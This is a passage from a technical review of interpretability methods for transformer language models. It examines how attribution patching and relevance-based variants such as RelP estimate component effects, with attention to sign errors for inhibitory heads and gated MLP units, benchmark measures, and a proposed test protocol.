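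Edin and colleagues chose the temperature of 2 using Gemma-2 2B on two datasets, and later found that the best value varied by model and dataset. This variation may explain part of the result on Qwen. They didn't repeat these removals on the circuit benchmark, so the softmax change could matter more there.

In the token tests, full GIM scored higher on comprehensiveness than AttnLRP, an older method, in 17 of 30 comparisons, lower in nine, and the same in four. Most differences were small. For GIM, Edin and colleagues adopted AttnLRP's rule of halving gradients at products.

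### Relevance patching

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers. LRP divides a model's output among its parts, working backwards layer by layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions in each layer should add up to the predicted token's logit.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives an efficient form that closely follows AttnLRP. It multiplies each input by a gradient, after changing the backward rules at nonlinearities, attention and normalisation. RelP uses a modified gradient of this kind but multiplies it by the difference between the contrasting and clean activations:

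RelP estimate = (contrasting activation − clean activation) · modified gradient

The rules for the modified gradient are:

| Function | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| SiLU(g) = g × σ(g) | Hold σ(g) constant |
| GELU(z) = z × Φ(z) | Hold Φ(z) constant |
| Product in a gated unit | Halve the gradient |
| Layer normalisation | Hold the scaling factor constant |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
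| Linear layer | Use the ordinary gradient |

The rule for activations replaces the slope of SiLU at g with SiLU(g)/g, which equals σ(g). This is the average slope between 0 and g, so the rule gives the exact change when a patch sets g to zero. The halving rule is also exact when both factors go to zero. Both rules suit LRP, which divides a whole output among its inputs, but patching in activations from a contrasting prompt rarely sets them to zero.

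As in GIM, holding the scaling factor constant leaves out the way normalisation rescales other components after a patch. Exact patching includes that rescaling.

The attention rule makes a head linear in its values. It also blocks every gradient through the attention weights, so the estimate for every query and key would be zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but didn't use it in their experiments. They backpropagated through the softmax in the ordinary way, so RelP as tested does not correct attention saturation. AttnLRP also propagates through the softmax.

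### RelP and switched-off units

Since σ(g) is always positive, RelP avoids the negative slopes that can give an estimate the wrong sign when a patch switches on a unit. The next table uses the earlier SwiGLU unit, with a second value of 2 and a gate that rises to 4. The metric falls by 1 for each increase of 1 in the unit's output, and the RelP estimates include the halving at the product.

| Clean gate value | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
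|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −7.86 | +0.056 | −0.004 |
| −4 | −8.00 | +0.84 | −0.14 |
| −2.4 | −8.26 | +1.28 | −0.53 |
| −1 | −8.39 | −0.72 | −1.34 |

RelP gives the correct sign in every row but recovers little of the effect. At −8, its estimate is about 2,000 times too small. It is also smaller in absolute value than the ordinary estimate, so this gate would rank lower by absolute score. For a ReLU unit that is off, the same rule would give an estimate of zero.

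Getting the sign right at the unit also does little to improve estimates further upstream. The earlier head raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 7.86 by opening this gate, so its exact effect is −6.86, but RelP estimates 1 − 0.004 = +0.996. If a head instead raises both the gate and the second value from 0 to 3, RelP misses the effect entirely, because each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor's clean value of zero.

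RelP's activation rule can introduce sign errors when a patch moves a gate value within SiLU's dip. If the gate value rises from −4 to −2, SiLU's output falls by 0.17. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.11, while RelP's rule predicts a rise of 0.04, before any halving.

### Comparison with exact patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts. Each contrasting prompt swapped the two names, and the metric was the difference between their logits. The table gives the Pearson correlations of attribution patching (AtP) and RelP with exact patching.

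| Model | MLP output, AtP | MLP output, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention output, AtP | Attention output, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
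| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its gains were largest on MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching is usually least accurate. Gains on attention outputs were smaller in most models, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention might help. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62.

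These correlations are across large components, not individual MLP units, so they don't test the gate estimates in the previous table. A Pearson correlation also ignores overall scale and depends heavily on the largest effects. Attribution patching's low correlation of 0.20 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small may be largely due to the first MLP layer, where its estimates are especially poor. Even with a correlation of 0.95, many small effects could have the wrong sign, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't count sign errors.

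The RelP experiments don't test the rules separately. For GPT-2 and Pythia, RelP changes only the backward pass through the activation functions and layer normalisation. Attribution patching was about equally accurate in versions of GPT-2 Small with and without layer normalisation, which suggests that the activation rule may account for much of RelP's gain on the residual stream.

### Circuits built with RelP

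Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to build circuits of sparse features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They selected features using 300 examples and tested the circuits on 100 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, although RelP needed only one backward pass. RelP did somewhat better for circuits of individual neurons, and for feature circuits that left out the parts of attention and MLP outputs that the sparse autoencoders did not reconstruct.

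In these experiments, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The tests excluded the first third of each circuit because early components often respond to specific words that may not appear in the test examples. This left out the early layers, where Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients had the clearest advantage over attribution patching. Pythia has no gated units, so the circuit results don't test RelP's halving rule either.

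## Evidence on the size and sign of inhibitory effects

The calculations for attention and MLP units show how attribution patching can shrink or reverse an inhibitory effect, but not how often this happens in trained models. None of the comparisons with exact patching covered so far reports a rate of sign errors or separate results for positive and negative effects. The available evidence comes from a few individual reversals, an early comparison of edge scores, some well-studied suppressing heads, and benchmark results that depend on signs only indirectly.

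### Accuracy measures that leave out the sign

Most of these studies treat attribution patching as a way to shortlist components, so they rank by absolute score. Kramár and colleagues compared ranks of absolute effects, and Zhang and Wang compared lists of heads sorted by magnitude. Zhang and colleagues averaged absolute errors. For an effect of −0.1, estimates of +0.1 and −0.3 have the same absolute error, but only the first has the wrong sign and would mislead a researcher about the component's role.

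The Pearson correlations that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues reported only loosely reflect whether exact and estimated effects have the same sign. If the two followed a joint normal distribution centred on zero with correlation r, the share with opposite signs would be arccos(r)/π. In GPT-2 Small, the reported correlations were roughly 0.98 for attention outputs and 0.20 for MLP outputs, which would correspond to opposite signs in about 6% and 44% of cases.

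Real effects don't follow such a distribution, because a few are large and most are close to zero. Suppose one head has an effect of −3, which the method estimates exactly, while 50 heads have effects of +0.02 and another 50 have −0.02. If the method reverses the sign of all 100 small effects, the correlation is still 0.99.

Zhang and Wang's reliability test on Pythia-410M implies a ceiling of about 16%, the closest available figure to a limit on the rate. Their sample mixes supporting and inhibitory heads and neurons and includes no queries or keys.

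### Individual reversals

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a clear sign reversal in a robotics model. It compares attribution patching with exact patching on layers of two models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for directional perturbations, one type of altered input, but exact patching gave a negative effect. The patches covered whole layers, where linear estimates tend to be poor, so this result is weak evidence about single heads or MLP units.

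*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how post-training shapes a model's refusals, warns that a component can have a positive score but a negative causal effect, or the reverse. It cites Syed and colleagues for this but doesn't report how often it happens. The 2023 version of their paper contains one of the earliest comparisons of estimated and exact effects, but doesn't report such a reversal.

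### An early comparison of edge scores

Syed and colleagues made this comparison on a small model completing the documentation of a Python function. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, which made it practical to patch its edges exactly. Attribution scores explained only 27% of the variance in exact effects (R² = 0.27). On the fitted line, the exact effect rose by 0.531 for each unit of attribution score, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

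The weak correlation explains the low slope equally well. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads:

slope = r × (standard deviation of exact effects / standard deviation of estimates)

Here r is √0.27 = 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531 / 0.52 = 1.02. The estimates were therefore about as spread out as the exact effects. If the estimates were the outcome instead, the slope would be 0.27 / 0.531 = 0.51, and the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates were half the correct size. The two numbers show that estimates and exact effects matched poorly, but not that the estimates were generally too large.

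Syed and colleagues give no separate fit for edges that lower the metric when patched, and they do not report how many edges get an estimate with the wrong sign. Their formula for the exact effect takes an absolute value, but their attribution score keeps its sign. If their plot of these effects follows that formula, it has no negative exact effects, and even perfect signed estimates would correlate imperfectly with the plotted values.

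Patching the edge with the largest attribution score slightly raised the metric. Attribution patching gave the right sign but overestimated the rise. As the edge's activation moved gradually from its clean to its contrasting value, the metric followed a concave curve, one whose slope keeps falling. Attribution patching extrapolates along the tangent at the start of the curve, and that line lies above the curve.

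Concave curves, which exaggerate positive effects, also make the estimate too high when the exact effect is negative, so the estimate is either too close to zero or positive. For example, if the metric changes by t − 1.5t² as t goes from 0 to 1, the exact effect is −0.5 and the estimate is +1.

Syed and colleagues found the same concave shape for the other outliers they examined, all of which were edges from the model's embeddings. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. If so, the shape may be specific to these edges and may not extend to inhibitory heads.

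### Heads that suppress a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses on the John-and-Mary task. Its name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and its negative name mover heads, which include L10H7, make that name less likely. Because researchers know what these heads do, they can check the sign of an attribution score without patching anything.

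Syed and colleagues grouped the edge scores in this circuit by the role of each edge's source head. Edges from name movers had mostly negative scores because patching them removes support for the correct name. Patching edges from negative name movers removes suppression of that name, so their scores were mostly positive. Attribution patching therefore usually gave the expected sign for the best-known inhibitory heads in GPT-2 Small.

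The few scores with the opposite sign may be correct. L10H7 lowers the prediction of a name, so a later head that suppresses predicted names suppresses it less. The edge between the two heads would then help the model predict the correct name, even though it starts at a suppressing head. Syed and colleagues considered exact patching too compute-intensive for this model, so they could compare the scores only with each head's known role.

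This is also an easy test for attribution patching. The heads are active on the clean prompt, and the edges carry their outputs, so the patch never passes through the heads' own softmax. The heads are close to the end of the model, with few nonlinear functions after them.

Edges from the S-inhibition heads had scores centred near zero. These heads change the name movers' queries to steer them away from the repeated name, so their influence has to pass through a softmax. Saturation could be shrinking the scores, but they could also be near zero because most edges from any head have little effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require exact values.

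A suppressing head can also distort the estimates for the heads it responds to. Nanda notes that after a researcher zeroes the output of the name mover L9H9, a later negative name mover suppresses the correct name's logit less. Suppose patching a name mover removes 2.0 of direct support and 0.8 of suppression, so the exact effect is −1.2. If the gradient doesn't capture this drop in suppression because the suppressing head's attention is saturated, the estimate is −2.0, which overstates the name mover's effect.

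Nanda describes a related problem with backup heads, which take over when a name mover fails. Their responses can cancel over the full patch but not at its start, so attribution patching assigns a large effect to a head whose exact effect is close to zero. Nanda considers this partly useful because it draws attention to the redundant head, but warns that the direction of the estimated effect may be wrong.

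### When a suppressing head is idle

The harder case is a head that suppresses nothing on the clean prompt but starts suppressing after the patch. The usual prompts for the John-and-Mary task don't produce this case. Nanda's contrasting prompt swaps the roles of the two names, so in both runs the model predicts a name that appears in the text, and the suppressing heads can act on it. Another common contrasting prompt introduces a third person, as in "John and Mary went to the store, Charlie gave the bag to". John and Mary are both plausible answers there, so L10H7 should still be active according to McDougall and colleagues' account of that head.

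If a patch does switch on an idle head, the size of the error depends on how much attention the head already gives to the word it will suppress. For a clean weight α and a patch that raises the word's score by Δ, the estimated change in weight is too small by a factor of

(exp(Δ) − 1) / (Δ × (1 + α(exp(Δ) − 1)))

The table uses a rise of 5.

| Clean attention weight | True change | First-order estimate | Too small by a factor of |
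|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.843 | 0.450 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.590 | 0.050 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 | 26 |

A head that rests with a thousandth of its attention on the word is saturated, but one with a tenth there hardly is. The suppressing head from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* may be in the saturated range on the colour task, depending on its attention weight on each colour word. A researcher can read these weights from the clean run before patching.

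### Absolute and signed rankings

Once every edge has a score, the researcher has to choose which edges go into the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, point out that researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the parts of a model that help it do a task, while others want every part that has a strong effect, including the harmful ones. The benchmark therefore has two measures. With f(k) for the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the edges,

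circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals from ten circuit sizes, ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. They subtract the contrasting activation from the clean one, so a supporting edge scores positive and an active inhibitory edge scores negative. This reverses the sign convention used so far for effects.

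*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports a competition on this benchmark, recommends CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour. CPR is suited to finding the parts that produce good performance, though Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can look complete without any inhibitory components.

The two rankings are also sensitive to different errors. For example, a model might have five edges that contribute +3, +2, +1, −0.5 and −1.5 to the metric, for a total of 4, with a contrasting metric of 0. The next table shows the results when all the scores are exact and when only the score of the strongest inhibitory edge is wrong.

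| Score of the −1.5 edge | CPR, signed ranking | CMD, absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (exact) | 1.075 | 0.250 |
| +1.5 (wrong sign) | 0.900 | 0.250 |
| −0.01 (almost missed) | 1.025 | 0.375 |

The sign error lowers CPR, because the signed ranking adds the inhibitory edge third instead of last. It leaves CMD unchanged, because the absolute ranking ignores signs, so a method with many sign errors could still do well on CMD. If the edge's score is instead close to zero, the absolute ranking adds the edge last, after a long stretch in which the circuit outperforms the model. CMD then gets worse by half, while CPR falls only slightly.

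### What the benchmark scores suggest about signs

Published scores on the name-completion task show a similar pattern. EAP-IG here is the version that interpolates between inputs.

| Model | CPR, exact | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, exact | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.21 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
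| Gemma-2 2B | – | 1.29 | 3.20 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | – | 0.85 | 2.08 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and contributes 0.25 to every CPR. Random scores give a CPR of 0.25 on GPT-2 Small, so random circuits recover almost nothing until they include the whole model. Without this fixed contribution, the smaller circuits chosen with exact scores have a weighted average faithfulness of (2.30 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 2.7. Leaving out the most inhibitory edges therefore makes the preference for the correct name, on average, nearly three times as strong as in the full model. With EAP scores, the average faithfulness is 1.3.

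EAP is almost as good as exact patching on absolute rankings in GPT-2 Small. It seems to find the strong edges but order them much less well by sign. The contrast is more extreme in Qwen, where EAP's CPR of 0.26 is no better than the 0.28 of random scores, but its CMD of 0.15 is far better than the random 0.72.

Sign errors would explain this pattern, but their rate can't be calculated from the scores. The circuit with half of the edges accounts for 40% of CPR. In GPT-2 Small, that circuit has about 16,000 edges, most with effects close to zero, so sign errors on many weak edges could matter as much as errors on a few strong ones. Ranking edges by absolute value is less sensitive to sign errors, because the top half will include nearly every strong edge, whether its effect is positive or negative.

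Exact scores are also an imperfect reference here. In Qwen, they give a CMD of 0.49, much worse than EAP's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for exact patching, or that interactions between edges matter. These interactions could also explain some of EAP's low CPR.

Selecting edges by signed score leaves out inhibitory edges by design, so for a study of inhibition it makes sense to select edges by absolute score and then patch them exactly to learn their signs.

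### A test that would give the rate

A direct measurement would compare signed effects at the places where the mathematics predicts trouble. It needs at least one model with gated MLP units, and two sets of prompt pairs. In one set, such as name completion, suppressing heads are active on both prompts. In the other, a repeated word is a likely continuation on only one of the two prompts, so that heads like L10H7 switch on or off. The test could run as follows:

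1. Choose one metric for each pair, such as the logit of the repeated word minus the logit of a fixed alternative, and use it in both patching directions.
2. Sample queries, keys and gate inputs. Add head outputs and MLP unit outputs as controls, and some earlier heads that act through the sampled nodes.
3. Patch each node exactly in both directions, and record the attribution estimate for each direction with the gradient from the run that receives the patch.
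4. On each prompt separately, replace the node's activation with its average over other prompts. If the metric rises, the node is inhibitory on that prompt.
5. Divide each estimate by its exact effect and sort the results into the groups below, before averaging over prompts.

| Estimate divided by exact effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | Overestimated |
| 0.5 to 2 | About right |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Underestimated |
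| −0.1 to 0.1 | Missed |
| Below −0.1 | Wrong sign |

The fourth step is necessary because lost support and added suppression can produce effects of the same sign. The groups also separate missed effects from wrong signs, which a count of signs would merge. For the SwiGLU gate that rises from −8 to 4, the effect of −7.86 counts as missed because the estimate of +0.056 is too small to mislead anyone about direction. When the gate starts from −2.4 instead, the estimate of +1.28 for an effect of −8.26 counts as a wrong sign.

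An evaluation should split its results by the size and sign of the exact effect, by node type, and by whether the inhibition was active in the run that received the patch. It should leave out effects no larger than the rounding error, because their signs are meaningless. Reporting the share of the total absolute effect that has the wrong sign would also help, since a few components can account for most of the error. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of it.

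Choosing nodes by how much the patch changes the attention weights or the activated gate would work better than choosing them by attribution score, which would exclude the false negatives the test is meant to find. A researcher can calculate these changes from stored activations without a gradient. Sampling equally from nodes with small, medium and large changes, then weighting each group by its true size, would give a false-negative rate for the whole model.

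Measuring a 5% rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,800 independent effects per group. Effects from the same prompt aren't independent, so the required number would be higher, and the margin of error should come from resampling whole prompts. Running two patches and two replacements per node, for 1,000 nodes on each of 100 prompt pairs, takes 400,000 forward passes. This would take just under an hour at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured for attention heads in Qwen3-8B.

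Repeating the estimates with the QK fix, and with the gate recomputed exactly, would show where the errors arise. Errors that disappear come from the patched head or unit itself. If errors remain, or are just as common among the output controls, they come from later layers.
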